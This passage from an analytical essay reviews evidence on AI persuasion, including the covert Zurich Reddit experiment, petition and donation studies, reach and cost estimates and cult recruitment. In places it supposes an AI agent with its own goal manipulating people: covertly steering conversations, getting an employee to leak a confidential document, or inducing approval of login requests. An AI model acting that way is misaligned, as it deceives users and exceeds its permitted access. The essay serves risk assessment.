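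| Salvi and colleagues, debates | Six demographic and political facts | Odds of greater agreement about 49% higher |
| *Levers* | Opinion, reasons for it and up to nine other facts | 0.4 points, on an average effect of about 9 |

These experiments used models released between 2023 and early 2025. Newer ones may make better use of the same facts.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. Salvi and colleagues held 150 debates in each condition, and the advantage of tailoring was barely statistically significant. The *Levers* experiments were far larger and measured the gain to within about 0.2 points.

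Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates. Its style was the same with and without the personal facts, and they suspect that the facts changed which issues it raised. A persuader who can make only two or three points has to guess which will matter to the listener. In a nine-minute conversation, a model can raise many points and respond to objections, and participants reveal a good deal about themselves. The 0.4 points in *Levers* therefore measure what a model gains by knowing a person in advance, beyond what anyone would learn by talking to them.

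Several positive results rely on what people say about a message. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, participants found political advertisements slightly more persuasive when they matched their personalities. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when they matched the reader's psychological profile. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) showed in three further studies that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of matched advertisements. But people can like a message without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy without consistently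 changing their decisions about donating to charity.

Facts such as age and party may also be a poor guide to which message will work. Coppock and colleagues found that Democrats, Republicans and independents responded alike to advertisements in 2016. When groups respond alike, the same message is best for all of them. According to Argyle and colleagues, Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested messages beforehand and used machine learning to find those that worked better on particular demographic groups. This method chooses messages using test results instead of a writer's guess about what will appeal to each group.

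Knowing people can also help a persuader decide whom to approach. In 2016, Working America concentrated on voters like those who had responded in its trials. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* describes a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no effect on average but mobilised certain subgroups. The tailoring experiments gave every participant some message, so they could not measure how much choosing the audience helps.

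### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested tailored arguments on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. The researchers posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments through 34 accounts without disclosing that AI wrote them.

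*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the experiment worked. Some comments were generic. For others, a second model read the user's posting history and inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, and the commenting model tailored its argument to those traits. A third group came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best in a tournament, and the winner was posted after a random delay. The researchers instructed the models not to prioritise ethical considerations.

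The researchers told the forum's moderators on March 17, 2025, and the moderators told the public on April 26. Users had not consented to being profiled or to debating a machine, and some of the researchers' accounts had invented personal histories. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level," and the site banned the accounts. The draft paper was taken down, the principal investigator received a formal warning, and the backlash ended the study's publication. Jaidka and Ahmed write that the backlash also halted the experiment, but by their own dates the experiment had finished before the moderators heard of it.

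Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them. In 43%, the model falsely claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal experience. About three quarters cited outside sources. Compared with human comments on the forum, the AI comments appealed to authority more often, disagreed more openly and relied less on personal experience.

They also found that 46% of the comments "targeted" an identity, but their examples include general mentions of teenagers and American tourists, so the figure does not measure how many comments were tailored to the reader. The accounts won deltas, reportedly 6 to 12 each, but the released data do not show which comments were tailored, generic or written by the specially trained model, so the archive cannot show whether tailoring worked.

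### Deeper knowledge of one person

People who worry about AI persuasion can reply that six facts from a questionnaire are a poor substitute for knowing someone well. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that hard-to-obtain information or repeated contact might have worked better.

A person's own reasons are more revealing than demographic facts, but the evidence that knowing them makes persuasion stronger is mixed. The models that argued with conspiracy believers answered the evidence each believer gave and had large effects. The *Levers* models also had participants' written reasons, but were almost no more persuasive with them. One possible explanation is that conspiracy beliefs often depend on unusual evidence that differs from believer to believer, while most people who oppose a tax do so for a few familiar reasons that a model can guess.

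A persuader can also learn by trial. The *Levers* researchers used the results of past conversations to choose a chatbot's replies, and their system learned, among other things, to prefer replies containing more factual claims. People seem to learn more slowly from such feedback, since the debaters Hackenburg and colleagues coached showed no clear improvement after seeing the results of their own conversations.

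All this learning was about what works on people in general. A companion app that remembers every conversation could learn what works on one user, but it would need many conversations. Suppose two styles of argument differ by 4 points in their effect on the user, and the app measures this by asking the user's opinion on a 0–100 scale before and after each conversation. If 40% of the variance in such answers is noise, as Bartels estimated, and their standard deviation is 25, the measured change in any one conversation will typically be off by about 22 points. The app would need about 250 conversations in each style to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

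A canvasser who calls once cannot learn what persuades a particular person. An app that the person talks to every day would learn it in about 16 months. It would take less time if it started from what had worked on similar users, or had a clearer signal than the person's stated opinions, such as whether they bought what it recommended. Researchers are also studying whether a model can read its listener's reactions during the conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* is about models that adapt to people's bodily signals without telling them.

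## Does a changed mind lead to changed behaviour?

The experiments on tailoring mostly measured opinions. But an agent gains social leverage only when people act for it, and what people do often differs from what they say. If behaviour is much harder to change than opinion, a persuader could win most of its arguments and still gain little leverage.

### Saying and doing

The sociologist Richard LaPiere gave the classic demonstration of the gap between attitudes and behaviour. Between 1930 and 1932, when prejudice against Chinese people was strong in the United States, he travelled the country with a young Chinese couple. They stopped at 251 hotels, campsites, restaurants and cafés, and only one, a run-down campsite, turned them away. Six months later he wrote to ask these businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no, 9 were unsure and 1 said yes.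 Another 128 businesses the couple had never visited gave nearly the same answers, according to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of university lecture slides.

The slides list several weaknesses in LaPiere's study. A manager may have answered the letter, while a clerk or waiter had dealt with the couple. The letter asked about Chinese people in general, but the staff had met two charming, well-dressed people who spoke unaccented English and usually had a white academic with them. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later writers misread the result, because LaPiere used "attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way. On that definition, he found a gap between people's real attitudes and their answers to a questionnaire.

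The businesses did something they later said they would not do. This kind of gap helps a persuader, because someone who would refuse a written request may agree when a pleasant person asks directly.

Psychologists later found that people's stated attitudes predict their behaviour better when the question is about the specific act. In a 1979 study of married women, attitudes to birth control in general had a correlation of only 0.08 with use of the contraceptive pill over the next two years, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Attitudes to using the pill during those two years had a correlation of 0.57. So a persuader who wants someone to do a particular thing may do better to change their opinion of doing it than their general outlook.

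### When experiments change intentions

Correlations cannot show whether changing someone's mind changes what they do. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to treatments and succeeded in strengthening their intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average and behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention and about 64% on behaviour.

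Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, describe three similar reviews.

| What the experiments changed | Number of experiments or treatments | Change in attitude or intention (standard deviations) | Change in behaviour (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, various behaviours | 87 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Intentions, various behaviours (Webb and Sheeran) | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
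| Intentions to exercise or eat healthily | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Intentions to exercise | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Behaviour changed between a third and four fifths as much as attitudes or intentions did. The true gap may be smaller, because the reviews included only experiments that found a statistically significant change in attitudes or intentions, which favours experiments that overestimated that change by chance. Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments in which intentions hardly changed (by 0.07) but behaviour still changed by 0.20. Either those experiments underestimated the change in intentions, or people can change their behaviour without first changing their intentions.

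Most of the gap between intention and behaviour comes from people who mean to act and then don't, according to *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016). An earlier review by Sheeran, cited in the Hong Kong vaccination study *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, found that about 47% of people who intend to act don't. Some forget, some miss the opportunity and some have second thoughts. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young people failed to do something they had intended to do five seconds earlier, and 24% failed when they had to divide their attention. Delay matters less when a persuader can get someone to act during the conversation.

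### Signing petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured real actions, whereas almost all earlier research on AI persuasion had measured opinions. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with leading AI models for about seven minutes. Each person in the treated group discussed one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the welfare of pigs and the voting system. The researchers told the models to persuade people to sign without revealing this aim. The control group discussed a neutral subject such as recycling.

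Afterwards everyone could sign the petition. The researchers counted people as signing only if they opened the petition page, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind it. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026, which used newer models and new instructions.

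Support for the petition rose much less than signing did, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. The 19.7-point rise in signing is at least 0.39 standard deviations, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is never more than 50 points. Behaviour moved more than twice as far as opinion, the reverse of the pattern in the health research. People could sign straight after the conversation, so nobody had time to forget. Some may also have signed because they guessed what the researchers wanted, although that would explain signing in their own name less well than a rating on a scale.

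The researchers then checked whether the versions of the chatbot that changed opinion most also won the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions, made by combining five models with three types of instruction, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. The second compared eight strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither differs reliably from zero, but with so few versions, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second, by a standard calculation.

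The evidence on information is firmer. Versions that participants said had taught them more also changed opinion more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The corresponding correlations with signing were −0.15 and −0.16. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinion but the worst for winning signatures.

| Strategy in the second experiment | Rise in signing (points) |
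|---|---|
| The model chooses freely among all the techniques | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Lead the person from shared values to a definite pledge | 20.6 |
| Give facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies, which included appeals to emotion and to future regret, fell between the last two rows. Even the worst strategy had a large effect on signing, and the best was only 7.5 points ahead of it. Effects on support for the petition ranged from almost none (0.02 standard deviations) to 0.25 standard deviations. What a chatbot says seems to matter a great deal for people's opinions, but less for whether they sign, as long as it asks them to.

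This weakens the inference from the expert studies described earlier, where the AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying more information. A persuader with more facts may be better at changing opinions but no better at getting people to act.

### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues explain these results with a distinction from political science between persuading, which here means changing the minds of people who disagree, and mobilising, which means getting people who already agree to act.

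Suppose 1,000 people hear about a petition. Of these, 400 agree with it, and 100 of the 400 would sign unprompted. The other 600 disagree and would not sign. One chatbot converts 60 of the 600, who then sign at the same one-in-four rate as the original supporters, adding 15 signatures. A second chatbot changes nobody's opinion but gets 240 of the original supporters to sign instead of 100, adding 140. An opinion survey would rank the first chatbot higher, although the second added more than nine times as many signatures.

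To check for this, the researchers compared people who had strongly supported the petition beforehand with everyone else. Signing rose mainly among the strong supporters, while opinion moved mainly among the others. The strong supporters could not move much higher on the opinion scale, but a further check suggested that this did not explain the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the rise in signing itself.

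Campaign research found that Working America raised turnout in North Carolina in 2016 but generally failed to change votes close to election day.

### Giving to Save the Children

The petition experiments did not include human persuaders. The fourth study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy from the petition experiments.

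The 2,888 participants had a text conversation with the AI, with a canvasser, or, in the control group, with an AI about something unrelated to Save the Children. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p.

The AI raised 14.7p more per person than the canvassers did. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and its donors gave 12.9p more on average. Nobody could give more than £1, so the 6 extra donors in every 100 people account for at most 6p of the 14.7p. More than half of the lead therefore came from larger gifts by people who would have given something anyway, which is closer to mobilising people than to converting them.

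The format probably favoured the AI. In the study of opinions, slowing the AI down and shortening its messages had erased its lead over debaters, but the team did not repeat that test with donations. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques, including ones its instructions did not mention, and the gap was largest for helping people make concrete plans. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

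About four and a half months later, the team gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second gift. The AI's lead shrank to 1.4p, with a margin of error that includes zero.

The fading of persuasion's effects limits a persuader who needs regular donations or lasting loyalty. It matters less to one who needs a single act. Save the Children keeps the first gift whatever the donor thinks later, and someone who has sent a password to a stranger cannot undo it by changing their mind.

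### A second ceiling or a way around the first?

An optimist can treat the gap between opinion and behaviour as a second ceiling, because most of a persuader's audience stops paying attention, only some of those who listen are convinced, and only some of those act. The exercise studies fit this view well, as do the conspiracy experiments, in which the models that raised belief in a theory did not reliably make people more willing to post in support of it. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested an AI chatbot that gives voters information and found no clear effect on self-reported turnout or on how people voted.

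The petition results do not fit this account. If people had to change their minds before acting, signing should have risen less than support did, and the most informative chatbots should have won the most signatures. For causes that already have supporters, a persuader can skip changing people's minds, the step that campaign research found so difficult.

This route is also limited, by the number of people who already agree. Most British petitions have plenty of sympathisers, but an agent with an unpopular goal may have very few. It can still choose whom to approach and which cause to appeal to. Suppose an AI system is trying to get a confidential document from a company. It may be unable to turn a loyal employee against the firm, but another employee may already think the public should see the document and have never got round to sending it.

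### From cheap acts to costly ones

The acts in these experiments required very little of participants. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to tests that ask people to give away a bonus fully applies to the Save the Children study, since participants had just received the £1. In AppcoUK's real campaigns, donors gave about £36 each of their own money. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the results may differ for larger or repeated gifts, votes and vaccinations.

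Persuasion probably has smaller effects on harder acts. Sheeran and Webb report that people carry out their intentions less often when the behaviour is difficult. In the first petition experiment, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 points but had smaller effects on the other acts measured. Participants could click a button up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation, and the conversations added only 2.3 clicks. The conversations also led participants to give the organisation an extra 4.9% of their bonus.

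Another possible explanation for these differences, besides how much each act demands of people, is that a persuader has most influence over the particular act it requests. The models had asked people to sign, not to click or give money. When the AI in the later study asked for money, gifts rose by 21.3% of the bonus, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different charities and models. The size of the bonus also made little difference within the range tested. Where participants had £2 or £4 to give from, the conversations added 12p, roughly 4% of the money, which was about the same share as in the experiment as a whole.

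Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, and a long record of field trials shows only small effects on turnout. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* found that letters from volunteers raised turnout in that election by 0.6 points in one campaign and by 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero, in another. These results cannot isolate the effect of the extra effort, because a letter is a much weaker message than a conversation and many people never read it. But they do show that it would be misleading to expect a 20-point rise in signatures to become a 20-point rise in turnout.

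An act that takes a person little effort can still be very useful to the persuader. Signing a petition takes about a minute and gives away a name and an email address. Approving a login request takes less time and could give an agent access to a company's systems. Employees who have learned to recognise the danger will hesitate more than the petition signers did, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The experiments are a better guide to requests that seem harmless than to acts that people know involve a sacrifice, such as breaking the law or giving up a job. Groups that get people to make such sacrifices usually lead them there through a series of smaller commitments, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this process.

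## How much of the laboratory effect survives in ordinary life?

Almost everyone in the experiments on petitions, donations and policy had agreed to take part, and the researchers usually paid them. In ordinary life, a persuader first has to get people to listen. In a 1992 book on public opinion, the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that almost all research on AI persuasion had measured only the second step.

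For a lasting change, durability matters too, and the three quantities multiply:

average influence per person targeted = reach × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts

The formula is exact if the message does nothing to people who ignore it and the middle term is the effect on the people who listened. It becomes an estimate when researchers take the middle term from volunteers in an experiment, who may be easier to persuade than the people a campaign reaches.

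### How many people agree to talk

Chen and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta that invited people to chat with a bot about a political issue. One version offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the bot.

Campaigns that sent text messages got similar results. In a Wisconsin court election, Defend Our Courts had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000 replied, the group told Wisconsin Public Radio. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 midterm elections in which 1.7% of the targeted voters answered the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. One vendor gave NPR a higher figure, saying that 5% to 10% of people answer AI campaign texts (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026), but others in the business consider texting a limited and annoying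 tool that AI won't improve.

People may also dislike the idea of a campaign using AI to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaign contacting them, through either a human or a chatbot, about an issue they had named. They reacted more negatively when the campaign used AI and when it tried to persuade them. Reactions to an imagined message are only a rough guide to how people respond to a real one.

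Suppose 1.7% of the people targeted by a text-message campaign reply, every reply leads to a conversation as long and attentive as those in the expert studies, and the campaign doesn't affect anyone else. The AI moved opinion by 13.9 points on a 0–100 scale in the first two of those studies, so average opinion among everyone targeted would rise by 0.017 × 13.9, or about 0.24 points. If 14% of the effect remains after ten months, as it did in the follow-up, the lasting rise would be about 0.03 points. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed reach.

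| Who has a full conversation | Reach | Rise straight afterwards (points) | Rise ten months later (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only repliers who stayed an hour or more | 0.17–0.34% | 0.02–0.05 | Less than 0.01 |
| People who answered the $1 advertisement | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Everyone who replied to the texts | 1.7% | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Everyone who replied, at the vendor's highest rate | 10% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

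A rise of 0.24 points is tiny, but so are the effects of ordinary campaigning. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 25, a 13.9-point shift moves about 21 in every 100 people who reply from no to yes. That is about 360 people for every 100,000 texted. At Kalla and Broockman's rate for contact in general elections, 1 voter in 800, it would be 125. The comparison favours the chatbot because its effect was measured on policy questions, where people are easier to persuade than in a race between famous candidates.

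Phone calls might hold people's attention better than texts. *The Sound of Persuasion*, an experiment in the journal PNAS by researchers at Brigham Young University and Purdue University, put about 4,300 Americans on the phone with a lifelike AI voice. Each call lasted two to three minutes, according to the Russian newspaper Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026). GPT-4o asked for the person's view on either defence spending or aid to the poor, then argued for the opposite view. On average, people moved toward the AI's position, and further on defence than on aid. The researchers designed the experiment to compare male and female voices, and found no overall difference in persuasiveness.

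So a spoken conversation of a few minutes can also change opinions. But participants had agreed beforehand to talk to an AI, so the experiment measured Zaller's second step, not how many people would stay on the line if a campaign called them unexpectedly. American campaigns also face a legal obstacle. The Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voice calls illegal after New Hampshire residents received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to skip the state's 2024 primary, Wisconsin Public Radio reports.

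### What a persuaded voter costs

Campaigns can buy attention, so we can also compare persuaders by the cost of each lasting convert. Chen and colleagues began with two survey experiments on more than 10,000 Americans. In the first, a chatbot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher both argued for letting illegal immigrants pay resident tuition at state colleges. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. Whether the chatbot presented itself as a human or an AI made no difference.

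They then worked out the price of a conversation. It was $2.39 on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, $2.64 through the Meta advertisement that offered $1, and $3.68 through a Meta advertisement that offered nothing. A lasting effect of 5 points means one convert for every 20 conversations, so a persuaded voter costs between $48 and $74. (Simon gives the published version's range as $48 to $75.)

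For comparison, the researchers priced a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents per view. They assumed that in ordinary life the video would have only 1% of its effect in the survey, or 0.05 percentage points. A campaign would then need 2,000 views, costing $100, to persuade one person.

The cost comparison between video and the chatbot depends almost entirely on the assumption that video keeps only 1% of its survey effect on YouTube. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much would survive. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, and the researchers used the lowest. With the median answer, a voter persuaded by video costs about $7. The researchers also assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole survey effect. If it also kept only 14%, each voter it persuaded would cost roughly $340 to $530.

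Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and say the exercise is meant to set bounds. Their figures are best read as the most favourable case for chatbots at the time, and newer models improve that case somewhat. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison, conversations about the same tuition policy had 1.5 times the effect of the campaign video. If that advantage lasted, it would cut the cost per convert by about a third.

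A chatbot campaign is also hard to expand. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so persuading 5% of them would win 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Chen and colleagues suspect that this estimate is too high, because people respond more readily to invitations from a university than from a campaign.

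### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

An assistant that people already use doesn't need to recruit them. To test what such an assistant could do, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

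| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The covert chatbot moved people about a tenth as far on the attitude scale as the open conversation did. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. Everyone in a survey experiment discusses the chosen policy, while people using an ordinary assistant may be asking about recipes or spreadsheets.

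The result is strong evidence against the common fear that a slightly biased assistant will quietly remake its users' politics within weeks. It is weaker evidence about why the effect was small. An average of 0.034 could arise because about 1 user in 11 discussed the policy, with the same effect as the open conversation, and the rest never raised it. In that case the limit is on reach, and a chatbot that steered conversations toward the policy might have a much larger effect. It is also possible that everyone heard some covert argument and almost nobody was moved, which would mean the limit is on the effect of covert argument itself.

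The covert chatbot in this experiment waited for users to raise the subject. Steering the conversation would be an obvious tactic for an agent with its own goal, although users might notice an assistant that keeps returning to tax policy. Any arguments the covert chatbot made early on also had weeks to fade, while the open conversation came at the end. The experiment concerned opinions on one economic policy, so it does not show whether a trusted assistant could get its users to do something for it, such as forward a file.

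*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which chatbots that answered in their usual way had no detectable effect on participants' political choices. The estimate was precise enough to rule out even a small effect. Chatbots instructed to argue for a side had a large and statistically significant effect.

### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible in elections, and that the 2026 midterms showed none. His main evidence is spending on ads. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising,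 had counted at least 164 such ads and $80 million in spending by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*), and $137 million by mid-October (*GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*).

Republicans nevertheless did badly, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing toward the side that paid for it, and that the polls would have partly missed that swing.

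These advertisements are poor evidence about AI persuasion, because most were conventional campaign videos made with AI tools. The Wesleyan count includes any advertisement "generated or enhanced" with AI. Making a video more cheaply doesn't make it more convincing, and using AI may make it less convincing where the law or the platform requires a label. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study by the political consultants' own foundation in which voters distrusted videos significantly more when they carried an AI disclaimer, whether the videos were real or fake.

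Some midterm campaigns did try AI conversation with voters. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters, though he called himself "personally pretty against AI" and described the choice as probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. The low reply rates show that such campaigns had trouble getting voters into a conversation, but not how far the people who replied were moved. Measuring that would require a comparison with a randomly chosen group of voters who got no texts.

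An election result cannot fill that gap. Campaigns spend most where they expect a close race or fear losing, so heavy spending and disappointing results can go together even when the spending helps. Any votes that AI messages won in September would already have been counted in the October polls, so they would not have appeared as a late swing. Above all, the expected effects are far smaller than the errors in the polls. In the 2016 experiments by Coppock and colleagues, one or two ordinary advertisements moved voting intentions by 0.7 points. If AI-made advertisements had worked twice as well on everyone who voted, the result would have shifted by 1.4 points, which a four-point polling miss in the other direction would hide. The texting campaign in the worked example would have added a quarter of a point. For the same reasons, a Republican landslide would not have been evidence that AI persuasion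 worked.

### Covert influence operations

Tadepalli also looks at governments that run propaganda campaigns, because they have fewer scruples than parties. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In the first report, it scored five operations on the Breakout Scale, which rates from 1 to 6 how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, so none had spread far. Many of the operators, apparently getting no replies from anyone else, had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

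In the formula's terms, these operations failed on reach, because few people saw them. Those who did saw short posts from strangers, which are less persuasive than a conversation. Tadepalli adds a commercial case. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but nobody appears to have measured it.

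The record has two other weaknesses as evidence for a ceiling. OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and one that talked to a few useful people in private would leave much less evidence than one that posted in public. The Breakout Scale measures spread, so it would give a low score to an operation that reached 50 people and persuaded ten officials. The early scores are good evidence that AI-written posts do not attract an audience on their own, at least with the models of 2024.

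### When people come to the AI

Tadepalli and Simon both see attention as the main obstacle. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks the difficulty of getting someone's attention, then shifting a view they already hold, will limit AI systems for the foreseeable future. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study probably hold their beliefs less strongly than other people do, and that door-to-door canvassers face people who want them to leave.

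This bottleneck applies to strangers who interrupt people, but more and more people start conversations with AI systems themselves. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users of the main chatbots in March 2025, and expect the risk to rise as use grows. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), published on the Chinese site Huxiu, argues that if AI becomes the single entry point for search, shopping and political information, a small effect per conversation would add up to great power for whoever runs the platform. It also warns that people have usually overestimated the influence of new media.

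An assistant's influence depends on whether people ask it about the decision in question. The eight-week experiment shows that daily use is not enough, since people may use an assistant every day without ever discussing the subject the persuader cares about. Suppose 40% of an assistant's users ask it about a ballot measure in the week they vote, and it moves each of them by 13.9 points. Average opinion among all its users then shifts by about 5.6 points, 23 times as much as in the texting example. How long the effect lasts hardly matters, because people ask just before they act.

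Such an assistant would have to pass for a neutral adviser, so it could not argue as openly as the chatbots in the expert studies. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot was less effective when it hid its aim, but it still got nearly twice as many people to choose a sponsored book as the search page did.

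## How do cults and controlling partners gain their hold?

In the experiments on AI persuasion, the persuader had a few minutes with each person, or at most eight weeks in the background. Religious groups and abusive partners can spend months or years on one person, and people under their influence have given up careers, families and even their lives. These cases are the strongest evidence from human persuaders that influence over an individual can be very large.

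The most extreme case is Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana led by the American preacher Jim Jones. In November 1978 Jones and more than 900 of his followers died there, most of them by drinking cyanide. *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) reports that they had rehearsed the ritual several times, that nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and that gunmen shot several people who tried to escape. Some of the deaths were therefore murders, and nobody knows how many of the adults died willingly. Even so, many seem to have followed an order that hardly anyone would take from a stranger.

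### Friendship before belief

In the early 1960s the sociologists Lofland and Stark followed a small group on the American West Coast whose members believed that the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon was the returning Messiah. The group was the first American branch of Moon's Unification Church, whose members the press later called "Moonies". *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) described how 21 people had come to join.

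"Becoming a World-Saver" (Lofland and Stark, 1965) proposes that a convert had to meet seven conditions. Three came before any contact with the group: lasting distress, a habit of looking to religion for solutions, and a search for a new faith after ordinary churches had disappointed. The newcomer then had to meet the group at a turning point, such as a failed exam or a move to a new town, form a close bond with a member, and have few outside ties strong enough to prevent conversion. To become a fully active member, the newcomer also needed daily contact with the group.

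People usually grew attached to the group's members while still finding its doctrine strange, so conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". One graduate student turned his life over to the group's missionary weeks before he settled his intellectual objections. A newly married student chose his wife over the group while he still thought its message was probably true, and took months to stop believing it.

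Agreeing with the doctrine did not by itself change how people lived. The missionary's first five American converts accepted her teaching many months before they gave the group their time and money, which they did only after she moved in with two of them, near two others who lived a few dozen yards away. Another woman agreed to live with the group only after 11 months of pressure, but was fully committed within two months of moving in.

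Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge also found that friendship was important in *Networks of Faith* (1980), which used the records of Mormon missionaries in Washington State. Knocking on strangers' doors led to about one conversion per 1,000 calls. When the missionaries first met someone in the home of a Mormon friend or relative, about half converted. Selection must explain part of this gap, since Mormons would have invited the friends who already seemed interested.

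Personal ties also keep people in. Everton's *Networks and Religion* gives figures from Stark and Bainbridge's study of a group that expected the world to end soon. Among members who were close relatives of the leaders, 14% left early, compared with two thirds of those with no relatives in the group.

Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the seven conditions on Nichiren Shoshu, an American Buddhist movement. Snow spent a year and a half inside it, and they analysed 504 members' testimonies from its newspaper. Of the 330 testimonies with enough detail, 82% came from people recruited by a friend or relative. Only 22% of the 330 had looked to religion for answers beforehand. Many converts said they had not known they were unhappy until they joined, so their accounts of earlier distress may be a product of conversion. They also did not have to cut outside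 ties, because the movement wanted them to recruit their families and colleagues.

Only the bond with a member and the intensive contact survived the test. Greil and Rudy's *What Have We Learned from Process Models* compared ten case studies and singled out the same two conditions. According to Breschel in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, Lofland later said he had not meant the model to apply to other movements.

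These studies mostly start from people who joined, so they can show that 82% of converts came through friends but not how many friends said no. To find that out, a researcher has to follow everyone a group tries to convert.

### Barker's count

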